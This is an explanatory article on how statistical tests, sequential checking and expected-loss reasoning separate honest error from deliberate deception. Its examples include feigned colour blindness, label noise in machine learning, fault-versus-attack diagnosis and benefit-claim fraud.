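Suppose 50% of deceivers and 10% of honest people fail each of two tests, so either failure alone has a likelihood ratio of 5. Suppose also that, among people who failed the first test, 60% of the deceivers and 40% of the honest people fail the second. The second failure then has a ratio of only 1.5, and the two together have a ratio of 7.5. With a base rate of 10%, the probability of deception after both failures is 45%. Multiplying 5 by 5 would give a ratio of 25 and a probability of 74%, which is too high.

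Scales from the same questionnaire can overlap even more. In De Marchi and Balboni's study, Fp and Fc correlated at 0.89, so treating high scores on both as separate evidence would count nearly the same thing twice.

Bayes' rule requires the correlation between tests within each group, honest people and malingerers, which shows whether the tests tend to make the same mistakes about the same people. Leonhard argues that researchers should instead measure overlap between tests across both groups together, and he found an average correlation of 0.92 between pairs of tests in 23 mixed data sets. However, two accurate tests will agree in a mixed group simply because both detect malingering.

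The calculation also has to include passed tests. In the example, 50% of deceivers and 90% of honest people pass each test, so every pass multiplies the odds of deception by 5/9. Leonhard reports that the 2020 criteria accept as few as two failures in seven tests. Even if all seven were independent, two failures and five passes would multiply the odds by only 5 × 5 × (5/9)^5, or about 1.3, whereas counting only the failures would multiply them by 25.

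## Deceivers who imitate noise

A forced-choice test exposes people who avoid the right answer so often that they score below chance. Someone who realises this can escape detection by getting about half the answers right. Orthey and colleagues asked whether anything other than the score reveals such people.

Feigners can be sorted into three levels by what they think the examiner is looking for. Those at level 0, fewer than 5%, follow the instructions and choose the right answers. Those at level 1, about 40%, expect right answers to expose them, so they choose wrong ones. Those at level 2, 45% to 50%, expect the examiner to look for too many wrong answers, so they mix right and wrong ones. This last strategy is the most common, and it largely explains why checking for below-chance scores misses about half of all feigners.

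### Feigning colour blindness with mixed answers

Orthey and colleagues told 84 students to feign red-green colour blindness. They gave the students a text, made to look like Wikipedia, which explained that red and green both look grey to people with the condition. They also warned that tests would check whether the condition was genuine, which encouraged the students to use level 2 strategies. The students then took the 100-trial test with red and green squares, and afterwards the researchers asked them to say honestly what they had done. The researchers excluded five who had ignored the instructions and six who had used another strategy, which left 73 who had mixed their answers.

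Of these, 37 took the standard test. The other 36 took a version in which the squares ranged from solid colour to very faint. Faintness should make no difference to someone who can't tell the two colours apart. But a feigner may suppose that even a colour-blind person would see the difference when the colours are strong, and so choose the green square more often on those trials. His right answers would then depend on how strong the colours were, which the researchers call a response bias. Half of the 10,000 simulated guessers served as the comparison group for each version.

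They report how well each measure worked as an *AUC*, short for "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of feigners flagged against the share of guessers flagged at every possible cut-off. The area under it is the probability that a random feigner looks more suspicious than a random guesser, which is the same kind of probability used earlier to compare De Marchi and Balboni's scales. Again, 0.5 is chance.

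| Version | Measure | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Number of right answers | 0.53 | 0.42 to 0.63 |
| Standard | Switches between right and wrong | 0.69 | 0.57 to 0.81 |
| Varying faintness | Number of right answers | 0.39 | 0.28 to 0.51 |
| Varying faintness | Switches between right and wrong | 0.58 | 0.47 to 0.69 |
| Varying faintness | Response bias | 0.70 | 0.61 to 0.79 |

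The number of right answers did not distinguish feigners from guessers in the standard test, as expected of people aiming for a chance score. In the other version, the feigners tended to get slightly more right than the guessers, so the AUC is below 0.5. Counting switches worked moderately well in the standard test but not clearly in the other version, perhaps because the students were attending to the faintness of the squares instead.

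An AUC of 0.70 is modest. At a cut-off that flags 5% of guessers, the response-bias measure flagged 10 of the 36 feigners (27.8%), which gives a likelihood ratio of about 5.6. Six of the ten chose the green square more often when the colours were strong, and four when they were faint. The other 26 feigners showed no significant bias, so passing this check lowers the odds of deception by only about a quarter.

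The results also describe only people who mixed their answers, and an examiner doesn't know in advance which strategy someone is using. Orthey and colleagues suggest checking for a below-chance score first and looking for switches or response bias only if the score isn't below chance. That would catch more feigners, but two independent checks that each flag 5% of honest people will together flag nearly 10% of them. The new checks also need many trials, which an examiner can easily run with coloured squares, but a robbery that someone claims to have forgotten may have only a few details to ask about.

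### Why invented randomness looks wrong

People who try to invent a random series of two options switch between them about 60% of the time, while a fair coin switches 50% of the time. Their series are also too balanced. *Heterogeneous Suppression of Sequential Effects in Random Sequence Generation* reports that invented series of ten flips contain exactly five heads more often than real ones do. People also consider series that switch 60% to 70% of the time more random than series that switch half the time, according to *The role of the working memory storage component*.

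Warren, Gostoli and colleagues (2017), in *A Re-Examination of “Bias” in Human Randomness Perception*, argue that this apparent bias may reflect how random sequences really look to someone with a limited memory. In three coin tosses, for example, heads followed by heads appears in three of the eight possible results, while heads followed by tails appears in four. The two pairs are equally common overall, because three heads in a row contain heads-heads twice. But someone who remembers only which pairs appeared in each short stretch will remember heads-tails more often.

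If people pick up this habit from experience, experience might also correct it. *Who “Believes” in the Gambler’s Fallacy and Why?* describes one condition in which people stopped switching too often after exposure to random sequences, and their switching rate fell to 50%.

The habit may also have been weaker than usual among Orthey's feigners. If all of them had switched 60% of the time, counting switches over 100 trials should have given an AUC of about 0.92, but it gave 0.69. A feigner could avoid the habit altogether by memorising a list of random digits and choosing the green square whenever the next digit was even.

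### A limit on every test

No statistical test could catch that feigner from his answers, however clever it was. To see why, let D(x) be the probability that a deceiver produces a result x, and N(x) the probability that noise produces it. A result can be anything the classifier records, such as a full list of 100 answers. Every test flags some set of results, S, so:

**detection rate − false-positive rate = the sum of D(x) − N(x) over all results x in S**

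This difference is largest when S contains exactly the results that are more probable from a deceiver than from noise. Adding any other result can't increase the sum, and leaving one of these out reduces it. Statisticians call the maximum the *total variation distance* between the two distributions:

**total variation distance = the sum of D(x) − N(x) over all x where D(x) > N(x) = ½ × the sum of |D(x) − N(x)| over all x**

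The two expressions are equal because D and N each add up to one, so the total by which D exceeds N for some results equals the total by which it falls short for the others. A test that decides partly by chance is an average of tests like these, so it can't exceed the limit either.

Suppose a test has just two questions, and a feigner gets half the answers right but switches 60% of the time.

| Two answers | Guesser | Feigner |
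|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 25% | 20% |
| Right, wrong | 25% | 30% |
| Wrong, right | 25% | 30% |
| Wrong, wrong | 25% | 20% |

The feigner is five percentage points more likely than the guesser to produce each of the two middle results, so the total variation distance between them is 10 points. The best test flags both results, which catches 60% of such feigners and wrongly flags 50% of guessers.

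More questions help if the feigner keeps up the habit. Over 100 answers, the best test flags anyone who switches at least 55 times. It catches about 84% of these feigners and wrongly flags about 16% of guessers. But if the feigner uses random digits to choose answers, the two distributions are identical, so the distance between them is zero for a test of any length, and every test flags feigners as often as guessers.

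The same condition appears in steganography, which means hiding a secret message inside something ordinary such as a photograph. Barni, Campisi and colleagues (2023), in *Information Forensics and Security*, explain that the hiding is perfectly secure if pictures with messages follow the same distribution as pictures without them. The sender can achieve this only by knowing that distribution. A person feigning colour blindness knows the distribution to imitate, because an honest guesser's answers are like coin tosses. Someone feigning a head injury would have to know which questions real patients fail, and how often.

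### What imitation costs the deceiver

The person feigning colour-blindness can imitate noise perfectly and still succeed, because he wants a chance score. Other deceivers profit only if their errors form a pattern. Suppose a claimant makes many reports of her earnings, and honest errors are £10 in her favour as often as £10 against her. If her errors follow the same distribution, her losses will cancel her gains on average. To make money, she needs more errors in her favour than against her.

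Random variation can hide some of this. Among n honest errors, the number in the claimant's favour varies around n/2 with a standard deviation of √n/2. A claimant who keeps her count one standard deviation above the average gains the value of √n errors. With 100 errors, 55 help her and 45 hurt her, so she gains £100. With 10,000 errors, a hundred times as many, she gains £1,000, only ten times as much. Barni and colleagues describe a similar square-root law in steganography. If the imitation is imperfect, the amount a sender can safely hide grows only with the square root of the number of pictures.

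Deceivers gain much more by imitating noise if honest errors already favour the sender. In the earlier example, claimants correct most of the mistakes that cost them money, so 80% of the remaining mistakes are in their favour. A deceiver who matches that rate gains the net value of 60 errors in every 100, since 80 are in the deceiver's favour and 20 are not.

A deceiver can also change more data without being detected if he looks at the true data first. Smirnov (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Random Samples*, analyses this problem for several kinds of data, including tosses of a biased coin. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. Someone who sees the results keeps a third of the heads, chosen at random, and reverses everything else. In 100 typical tosses, 20 heads stay as they are, 40 heads become tails and 40 tails become heads. There are still 60 heads in random order,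 so no test can detect the change, although 80 results are false. If he had reversed 80 tosses without looking, there would be only about 44 heads, and the change would be detectable in a long enough series. Smirnov proves that the change is also detectable in a long enough series if someone looks first but reverses clearly more than 80% of the tosses. Statistical tests may therefore be less likely to catch people who edit genuine records than people who alter them blindly.

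When a deceiver needs only one false claim, there may be no pattern to find. A claimant who hides a savings account can fill in her form exactly as she would have if she had forgotten about it. The likelihood ratio between hiding and forgetting is then 1, so the form gives a classifier no evidence of which happened. She loses nothing by imitating an honest mistake, because she only needs to leave out the account once.

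### Random and malicious errors in training data

The difference between the two kinds of error also matters when a program learns from examples that people have labelled, such as claims marked "correct" or "incorrect". Learning theorists call all wrong examples "noise", even when someone has corrupted them on purpose. In their simplest model, which Dana Angluin and Philip Laird proposed in 1988, each label has the same probability η of being wrong, and η is less than one half. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives a formula for how often a rule will disagree with the noisy labels if its true error rate is R:

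**disagreement with the labels = η + R(1 − 2η)**

If 20% of labels are wrong, a rule with a true error rate of 5% disagrees with 23% of the labels, and a rule with a true error rate of 15% disagrees with 29%. The better rule still disagrees less at any noise rate below one half, so the program can choose the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels.

Random noise does make the rules harder to tell apart. With 40% of labels wrong, the same two rules disagree with 41% and 43% of the labels, so the program needs more examples to see which is better. Suppose one of 1,000 candidate rules is perfect, and the program must have a 95% chance of finding a rule with less than 5% error. Diochnos proves a bound which implies that about 23,500 examples are enough at a noise rate of 20%, and about 212,000 at 40%.

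Michael Kearns and Ming Li studied *malicious noise*, in which an adversary may replace a random share η of the examples with anything. They proved that no learning method can guarantee an error below ε if η is ε/(1 + ε) or more. Guaranteeing an error below 10% therefore requires a noise rate below one in eleven.

Diochnos gives a short proof, illustrated here for ε = 10%. Suppose 90% of claims are of an ordinary type and 10% are of a rare type. Two possible rules agree about the ordinary claims but give opposite answers for the rare ones. Out of every 110 examples, the adversary replaces ten with rare claims that have the wrong label. The other 100 are honest and contain 90 ordinary claims and ten rare ones with the right label. The rare claims therefore have each label equally often, whichever rule is true. The program can't do better than picking one rule, and if it picks the wrong one,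 it will misclassify 10% of all claims. More examples don't help, because they arrive in the same proportions.

Malice alone doesn't explain why this kind of noise is so harmful. Diochnos also presents a result by Robert Sloan about an adversary who gets random opportunities to change a label, can decline any of them, and can't change anything else. If the true rule is among the candidates, the number of examples that suffices for random noise also suffices here. Each time the adversary leaves a label alone, the true rule has one fewer disagreement, and no bad rule can improve by more than that.

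An adversary who can choose which examples to corrupt is the most dangerous. He may be able to make a program wrong about a tenth of all cases by relabeling just over half of the examples in that tenth, or just over 5% of the total. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, call corruption of a chosen set of examples *nasty noise* and give formulas for the best achievable error under both nasty and malicious noise. The table uses those formulas, and Diochnos's results for labels, to compare four scenarios with the same noise rate and unlimited data. It assumes that the program must give a definite answer for each case.

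| How 5% of the examples may go wrong | Lowest error the program can guarantee |
|---|---|
| Random examples get the wrong label | Close to 0% |
| An adversary may relabel random examples | Close to 0% |
| An adversary may replace random examples | 5.3% |
| An adversary may replace examples of his choice | 10% |

Knowing what normal input looks like can reduce the damage. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) proves that a method designed for a known distribution of unlabelled examples can bring the error close to the noise rate, even under nasty noise. For each possible rule, the method calculates how much of the data the adversary must have corrupted if that rule were true.

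Honest examples are always right in the malicious model, so if the same claim appears with both labels, the adversary must have supplied at least one of them. Blanc and colleagues show that methods that ignore such pairs can lose useful information about the adversary. With real users, a contradiction would not prove that an adversary was involved, because honest people contradict themselves too.

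### Testing whether errors are random

The right method depends on the kind of noise, so it would be useful to test the data first. Goel, Klivans and colleagues (2025) developed the first efficient way to do this in *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms*. They studied rules that add up an example's weighted features and output "yes" if the total is positive. They assumed that the features follow a bell curve and that each label has less than an even chance of being wrong, though some labels may be more likely to be wrong than others.

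Nobody can test directly whether labels are wrong at random. That would require knowing how often each possible example is mislabeled, but with continuous features the same example never appears twice. Goel and colleagues instead fit a rule and look at the examples whose labels disagree with it. If labels are wrong at random, these examples should be spread across the range of features much as the others are. When some examples are allowed to be mislabeled more often than others, the spread can be uneven, so the test checks only whether any region has too many disagreements. If the data fail the test, the method returns no rule.

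Passing means the chosen rule fits the labels nearly as well as the best rule of its kind. Goel and colleagues guarantee this even if the data did not come from the assumed model, but only for the labels as given. As with the annotators' labels earlier, the data could pass even if every label had been reversed, so a pass isn't evidence that the labels are honest.

The method also stops being efficient when the noise rate reaches one half and the labels become coin tosses. Goel and colleagues show, under a standard assumption from cryptography, that no efficient test can tell some data with a real pattern from coin tosses. The total variation distance between the two may be large, but finding the difference would take far too much computing. A deceiver therefore doesn't always have to imitate noise perfectly to escape detection.

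### Faults and attacks that enter by different routes

Engineers face a similar problem when a machine malfunctions and they need to know whether a part has failed or someone has hacked the machine. Roy and Dey (2023), in *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks*, separate the two by where the disturbance enters. An attacker who falsifies the commands to a machine's motors can push it only in directions the motors can, while a broken part may push it in others.

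Their method estimates the disturbance from the machine's behaviour and measures how far it is from anything an attack could produce and from anything a fault could produce:

**M = distance from the possible attacks − distance from the possible faults**

If M is positive, the disturbance is closer to a fault, and if M is negative, it is closer to an attack. In Roy and Dey's simulated machine, an attack affects two measured quantities in the ratio 3 to 2, and a fault affects them in the ratio 2 to 5. Suppose the estimated disturbance is 4 for the first quantity and 9 for the second. It is 5.3 from the nearest possible attack and 0.4 from the nearest possible fault, so M is 4.9 and the method classifies it as a fault.

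If the attacker can send commands that have exactly the same effect as a fault, M is zero and the method can't distinguish them. This could happen if the motors could move the two quantities independently. The method also assumes that engineers know how faults affect the machine, that a fault and an attack never happen together, and that the attacker hasn't falsified the sensor readings. Roy and Dey tested it on one simulated fault and one simulated attack. It classified both correctly once its estimates had settled, but two cases are too few to estimate how often it would be wrong in practice.

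Other engineers add a second source of evidence. *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems* (2025) proposes putting one detector beside the machine and another beside its controller, because faults and attacks affect the two detectors differently. *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks* (2026) argues that in small-scale energy systems, physical measurements alone don't separate faults from attacks accurately enough, and combines those measurements with computer logs.

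A claims office can apply the same idea to the undeclared savings account. If the claimant also sent a bank statement with altered figures, forgetfulness can't explain the alteration. The statement helps the office distinguish deception from forgetfulness only because a deceiver might alter it and a forgetful person would not.

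## Asking, waiting and checking before deciding

An office that suspects a claimant of hiding a savings account can ask her for a bank statement before deciding. Asking takes staff time, and an honest claimant may have to wait for money she needs. Another check is worth the staff time and delay only if its result could change what the office does.

Suppose the office thinks there is a 30% chance that a claimant is deceiving it, and that paying a deceiver or refusing an honest person would each cost £100. (These figures are invented.) If it decides now, it will pay, with an expected loss of £30. It could instead run a check that 80% of deceivers and 10% of honest people fail, and refuse anyone who fails. It would then pay a deceiver in 6% of cases and refuse an honest person in 7%, so the expected loss would fall to £13, which makes the check worth up to £17.

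If the chance of deception is only 5%, the same check is worth nothing by itself, because a claimant who fails it is still only 30% likely to be a deceiver and the office would pay her anyway. But it may be worth running as the first of two checks, because someone who fails two such independent checks is 77% likely to be a deceiver, which changes the decision. If only people who fail the first check take the second, this is worthwhile if each check costs less than about £2.

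QuantEcon's lecture *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald's Problem* works out the best rule for deciding when observations arrive one at a time. The decision-maker keeps observing until the probability of an explanation falls to a lower threshold or rises to an upper one. In the lecture's example, either mistake counts as a loss of 25 and each observation as a loss of 1.25. Starting from 50%, the best rule stops when the probability falls to about 26% or rises to about 79%. In 500 simulated cases, it took 2.8 observations on average and gave the right answer 80% of the time. More observations would have prevented some mistakes, but the loss from making them would have been greater than the loss they prevented.

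*How Much Evidence Should One Collect?* (Heesen 2013) also starts from even odds and treats both mistakes as equally bad. If a mistake is no more than 13 times as bad as having to make one observation, the best policy never makes more than one. Even if a mistake is 100 times as bad, it's never worth waiting until one side leads by more than four. When observations point the right way 60% of the time, reaching a lead of four takes about 13 observations on average and still leaves a one-in-six chance of being wrong. Heesen concludes that only the most important questions merit extensive investigation. Whether a claimant committed fraud may well be one of them, since a wrong answer can harm her far more than sending a hundred letters would burden the office.

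### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the standard method for deciding after each observation whether to stop, which he called the *sequential probability ratio test* in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). The ratio is the likelihood ratio, which the examiner updates after every answer.

If the man who says he can't tell red squares from green ones is guessing, he will choose correctly 50% of the time. We will assume that if he is avoiding the right answer, he will choose correctly 40% of the time.

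1. The examiner chooses the error rates. Here, she accepts that the test will class 1% of guessers as deceivers and miss 10% of deceivers.
2. She turns these rates into two bounds. The upper bound is (1 − miss rate) / false-positive rate, or 0.90/0.01 = 90. The lower bound is miss rate / (1 − false-positive rate), or 0.10/0.99, which is about 0.10.
3. She starts with a ratio of 1. Each wrong answer multiplies it by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.
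4. If the ratio reaches 90, she stops and concludes that the man is avoiding the right answer. If it falls to 0.10, she stops and concludes that he is guessing. Otherwise she asks another question.

The upper bound works because any series of answers that brings the ratio to 90 is 90 times as probable from a deceiver as from a guesser. If 90% of deceivers reach that bound, only about 1% of guessers do. The bounds are approximate because the ratio usually jumps slightly past them, an effect that *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) calls overshoot.

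A man who gets 38 right out of 100 has a ratio of about 17, which lies between the bounds, so the examiner should keep asking. Ten more wrong answers in a row would take the ratio past 90, and 23 right answers in a row would take it below 0.10.

To find the average length of the test, one works with logarithms, because multiplying ratios means adding their logarithms:

**average number of answers = average logarithm of the final ratio / average change in the logarithm per answer**

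For a deceiver, each answer raises the logarithm of the likelihood ratio by an average of 0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8, or about 0.0201. The ratio ends near 90 for 90% of deceivers and near 0.10 for the rest, so its final logarithm averages 3.82. Dividing 3.82 by 0.0201 gives an average of roughly 190 answers. The same calculation gives roughly 110 for a guesser. Guessers finish sooner because the lower bound is closer to the starting point. A test of fixed length with the same error rates would need about 320 answers from everyone.

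Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with error rates as low as those of the sequential probability ratio test needs fewer observations on average, whichever explanation is true. *A Simple Geometric Proof of the Optimality* (Pabbaraju, Valiant and Verma, 2025) gives an elementary proof for a coin that favours either heads or tails by a known amount. The best way to decide which side it favours is to keep tossing until one side leads by a fixed number. The proof turns any other rule into this one through small changes, none of which noticeably increases the combined penalty for errors and tosses.

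How sure the examiner can be at a ratio of 90 depends on the base rate, so she can't assume it is 99%. If 5% of the people she tests are deceivers, someone who reaches the upper bound is about 83% likely to be one. If 1% are, the probability is 48%.

The test's efficiency also depends on the assumption that deceivers get 40% of the answers right. A deceiver who gets 45% right will answer about 250 questions on average, and the test will catch him only about a third of the time. A deceiver who gets half right will nearly always pass.

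An examiner can't get the same benefit by extending an ordinary test whenever she dislikes the result. Suppose she gives 100 questions and fails anyone with a score that a guesser would get less than 5% of the time. If she gives everyone who passes another 100 questions and applies the same 5% limit to their combined score, she will wrongly fail about 7% of guessers. With enough extra rounds, she could fail almost all of them.

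*Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains how to avoid this problem. An examiner who uses likelihood ratios from the beginning can multiply her running ratio by the ratio from each new batch of answers and decide at any point whether to continue. No more than 1% of guessers will ever reach a ratio of 100, however long she continues. This limit holds only if she includes every batch, even those that favour the man's honesty. An office loses this protection if it keeps checking a claimant until something looks wrong and leaves out the checks the claimant passed.

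### Waiting to see whether a deviation persists

Few services can ask a user 200 test questions, but many will hear from the same user again. *Accident or Intention* (Au and Nau, 2006) studies how a program can use later behaviour to judge whether an earlier act was deliberate. It uses the *iterated prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player gets three points if both cooperate and one if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets five and the other gets none.

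In a 2005 competition, each game lasted 200 rounds and the computer reversed 10% of moves at random. Neither player could tell which moves it had reversed. This causes problems for *tit-for-tat*, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. If both players use it, a single accidental defection can set off a long series of retaliations.

Au and Nau's program first assumed that the other player was using tit-for-tat, and then learned from that player's moves. If the player responded in the same way several times to the same situation, the program recorded this as a rule. When a later move broke a rule, the program counted further violations but kept acting as if the rule still held, instead of retaliating immediately. A single move that followed the rule reset the count to zero. The best version didn't conclude that the player had changed until the count went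 above four.

Such patience is reasonable because a long game gives accidents many chances to occur in a row. The chance that any two particular consecutive moves are both accidents is only 1%, but a game of 200 rounds contains 199 overlapping pairs of moves, so the chance of at least two accidents in a row somewhere in the game is 84%. For three in a row it is 16%, and for four it is 1.8%. Each program played 825 games, of which, on average, about 693 would include two accidents in a row and 15 would include four. If a service treated two errors in a row as a sign of deception, and its honest users made random errors 10% of the time, it would wrongly suspect 84% of them within their first 200 entries.

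The best version of the program came third out of 165 entries, with an average score of 408 points per game. The two programs above it each had 19 helpers that sacrificed their own scores to raise the leader's. Tit-for-tat came 33rd with 388 points. A more forgiving strategy, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, came 30th with almost the same score. Against opponents outside such teams, the forgiving strategy reached mutual cooperation in 55% of rounds and Au and Nau's program in 54%. But the forgiving strategy cooperated while its opponent defected in 20% of rounds, compared with 15% for the program. So the program seems to have gained from learning how each opponent behaved, as well as from being patient.

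Waiting makes the program respond late to a player who really has changed. It also leaves the program vulnerable to what Au and Nau call a "hypocrite", a player that behaves like tit-for-tat most of the time but occasionally defects on purpose. The program can't distinguish these defections from accidents. A user who slips one false claim in among many true ones would have the same advantage over a classifier.

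In *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*, which Au and Nau also published in 2006, the program treats a deviation as noise if it doesn't persist and as a change in the other player's behaviour if it does. This works in the game because all the noise is random. With people, persistence is evidence against random noise but not against honest misunderstanding, so a service that infers deception from persistence will wrongly suspect people who have misread the question.

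### How people respond when accidents are possible

Experiments suggest that people are patient in much the same way. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people play the prisoner's dilemma for money while a computer reversed some of the moves, usually one in eight. Players knew how often this happened but saw only their partner's final move, not the intended one. When the benefits of cooperating were large enough to sustain it, players cooperated in the round after a partner's first defection 63% to 77% of the time. In comparable games without accidents, the rate was 13% to 42%. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in a database of replications, records one later attempt to repeat the study, which succeeded.

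Patience did not always pay. When cooperating brought only a small benefit, players who always defected earned the most.

In *It's the thought that counts*, Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015) then showed players what their partners had intended as well as what had happened. The table gives the share of moves in which players chose to cooperate.

| Benefit of cooperating | Intentions hidden | Intentions visible | No accidents |
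|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the cost | 32% | 60% | 49% |
| 4 times the cost | 59% | 75% | 78% |

When a partner's intention and actual move differed, players' next choices matched the intention 82% of the time. They also used simpler strategies. When intentions were visible, 74% to 81% of the cooperative strategies relied on no more than the previous round, compared with 43% when intentions were hidden. Rand and colleagues suggest that players who couldn't see intentions remembered more rounds partly to work out what their partners meant to do.

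These results suggest that a classifier should put extra effort into getting good evidence of intent. But the players had a computer that reported intentions truthfully, whereas a claims office usually has only the claimant's own account, which a dishonest claimant can make up.

### What different checks can rule out

Au and Nau doubt that messages between players who don't fully trust each other can show for certain which moves were accidents. An explanation can still be convincing if it fits what the sender has done before. They retell a British officer's story from the First World War, in which shells landed while British and German soldiers were standing in the open. A German shouted an apology, blaming "that damned Prussian artillery". Au and Nau argue that the British believed him because the German infantry had been keeping the peace. A claimant who says she forgot an account is likewise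 more credible if she has promptly reported other changes that reduced her payments.

Different checks test different explanations:

| What the office does | What happens | What becomes less likely | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the question in the same words | The answer is the same | A slip of the hand | Misunderstanding or deception |
| Rewords or explains the question | The answer is the same | Misunderstanding of the words | A false belief about the facts, or deception |
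| Asks neutrally what the person included | She describes a different reading of the question | A random slip | Misunderstanding, or an invented excuse |
| Consults an independent record | The record agrees with her | A wrong answer | An attempt to mislead that happened to be true |
| Consults an independent record | The record disagrees with her | That both are right | An error in the record, an honest error or deception |

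The office learns little from repeating a question in the same words if the person can see or remember her first answer, because she may just copy it. Rewording the question is a better way to reveal misunderstanding. Asking the Dogslife owners "Does anyone who lives with you smoke, even outdoors?" would probably have avoided the confusion over smoking "in the household". The new question has to be about the same fact, or an honest person will have good reason to change her answer.

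A clarifying question is neutral if it doesn't accuse the person or show her which answer would help her. "Which accounts did you include in this total?" invites her to explain how she understood the form. "Are you sure you've told us about all your savings?" warns a deceiver that the office suspects something, and may frighten an honest person into changing a correct answer.

How much the office can learn from a reply depends on how often deceivers and honest people would give it. Suppose a claimant has repeated the same wrong answer, and the office thinks misunderstanding is four times as likely as deception. The office then explains the question. Of those who misunderstood, 90% would now correct their answer, but so would 50% of deceivers, who see a chance to escape without blame. (Again, these figures are invented.) If she corrects her answer, the probability of deception falls from 20%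 to about 12%. If she repeats it, the probability rises to 56%. The explanation has helped the office distinguish misunderstanding from deception, which asking again in the same words could not do. Still, neither reply proves whether she lied. She may repeat her answer because she sincerely believes, for instance, that a joint account belongs to her husband.

Checking a record avoids relying on the person's honesty only if the information in it didn't come from her. A database that copied its figure from her last form contains only what she reported. Records can also be out of date or belong to someone else, so a second record may be needed to interpret the first. For example, if travel records suggest that a parent receiving Child Benefit has left Britain, employment records may show that she is still working there.

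Most records show only whether a statement is true, but some also show what the person knew. If bank records show that a claimant moved money into her undeclared account the day before she signed the form, she is unlikely to have forgotten the account, though she may have misunderstood whether she had to declare it.

An office should usually check the records it already holds before it questions anyone. The claimant doesn't have to do anything for this check, which may settle the matter immediately and doesn't give a dishonest claimant time to prepare a story. If a discrepancy remains, the office should let the claimant explain it, because she may know why the record is wrong.

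### Checks that honest people don't finish

Honest people may fail to complete a demanding check because they are ill, can't find a document, or decide that a small payment isn't worth the trouble, but the office sees only that they didn't reply.

Suppose an office asks 1,000 people for a document after their answers conflict, and 140 of them are deceivers. If 80% of the deceivers and 30% of the honest people don't send it, that leaves 112 deceivers and 258 honest people, so only 30% of those who don't reply are deceivers. If the office made the document so easy to send that just 5% of honest people didn't send it, only 43 honest people would be in that group, and deceivers would make up 72% of it. Making the check easier therefore makes silence much stronger evidence of deception, provided it doesn't also make the document easier to forge.

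The Department for Work and Pensions counts missing evidence as fraud, so the accuracy of its fraud figures depends partly on how many honest people give up. An office that never hears from these people again may also think its check works well, because everyone who completed the check and got paid seems genuine.

A burdensome check can deter deceivers, but mainly those with little to gain. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* gives the example of a company that knows its drug doesn't work. A trial costs $10 million, and a useless drug has a 5% chance of passing. If approval would bring in $100 million, the company would lose $5 million on average by running the trial, so it has no reason to try. If approval would bring in $1 billion, the company would gain $40 million on average. Likewise, a long form may discourage an honest person who is owed £5 a week without stopping a deceiver who hopes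 to get thousands.

An office can find out who its checks are removing by contacting a random sample of the people who gave up and helping them finish. If most of them are entitled to their payments, it should make the check easier and stop treating silence as a sign of fraud.

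## Choosing a response without settling the motive

An office can run every sensible check and still not know whether a claimant lied, but it has to respond to her claim. The best response depends on how likely it is that she lied and on how much harm each response would do if the office were wrong about her.

The *expected loss* of a response is the average of its possible losses, weighted by their probabilities. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the standard rule of choosing the response with the lowest expected loss. This can mean acting as if the less likely explanation were true. For instance, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

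In Elkan's example, the bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment, because this may prevent further fraud, and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one, because this annoys the customer. If it approves the payment, it earns 2% of the amount if the payment is legitimate and loses all of it if the payment is fraudulent. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $10 payment if the probability of fraud is above 40%, a $100 payment if it is above 15%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above 4%. So even within one bank, how much evidence of fraud is enough depends on the size of the payment.

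### A table of losses

Suppose an office knows an input is wrong but not whether the cause is noise or deception. It can accept the input, set it aside and ask for a check, or penalise the person. The losses below are invented and include harm to the claimant as well as money. The last three columns give the expected loss at three probabilities of deception.

| Response | Loss if noise | Loss if deception | At 14% | At 47% | At 98% |
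|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the input | 2 | 10 | 3.1 | 5.8 | 9.8 |
| Set it aside and check | 1 | 2 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Penalise the person | 50 | 0 | 43.0 | 26.5 | 1.0 |

The probability of deception is 14% for the user who contradicted an earlier answer and 47% for the man who picked the green square 38 times out of 100. Checking is the best response to both, even though the second is more than three times as likely to be a deceiver.

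If p is the probability of deception, checking has an expected loss of 1 + p and penalising has one of 50 − 50p. These are equal when p is 49/51, so checking is best until deception is about 96% probable. The same threshold comes from a general formula:

**probability above which to penalise = extra loss if the person is honest / (extra loss if honest + loss avoided if deceptive)**

Penalising an honest person does 49 units more harm than checking her, while penalising a deceiver does only 2 units less, so the threshold for penalising is 49/(49 + 2), or about 96%. The office needs strong evidence because a mistaken penalty does so much harm. How common deception is affects how often anyone reaches the threshold, but not the threshold itself.

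Accepting the input is never best here, because it costs more than checking, whatever the user's motive. As Elkan points out, the office can rule out such an option without estimating any probabilities. This holds only because the office already knows that the input is wrong. If the input might be right, accepting it could cost nothing, while a check would still cost 1. The office should then accept the input whenever twice the probability of noise plus nine times the probability of deception is less than 1. If only one of the two were possible, it could tolerate almost a 50% chance of noise, but only an 11% chance of deception.

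### When the motive changes the response

Other losses give different thresholds:

| Change to the losses | Accept | Check | Penalise | Best at 14% | Best at 47% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | Below 96% | Above 96% | Check | Check |
| The penalty is a warning that costs an honest person 2 | Never | Below 33% | Above 33% | Check | Warn |
| Every check costs 3 more | Below 29% | 29% to 90% | Above 90% | Accept | Check |
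| The office must stop payment during a check, which costs an honest person 30 | Below 78% | 78% to 91% | Above 91% | Accept | Accept |
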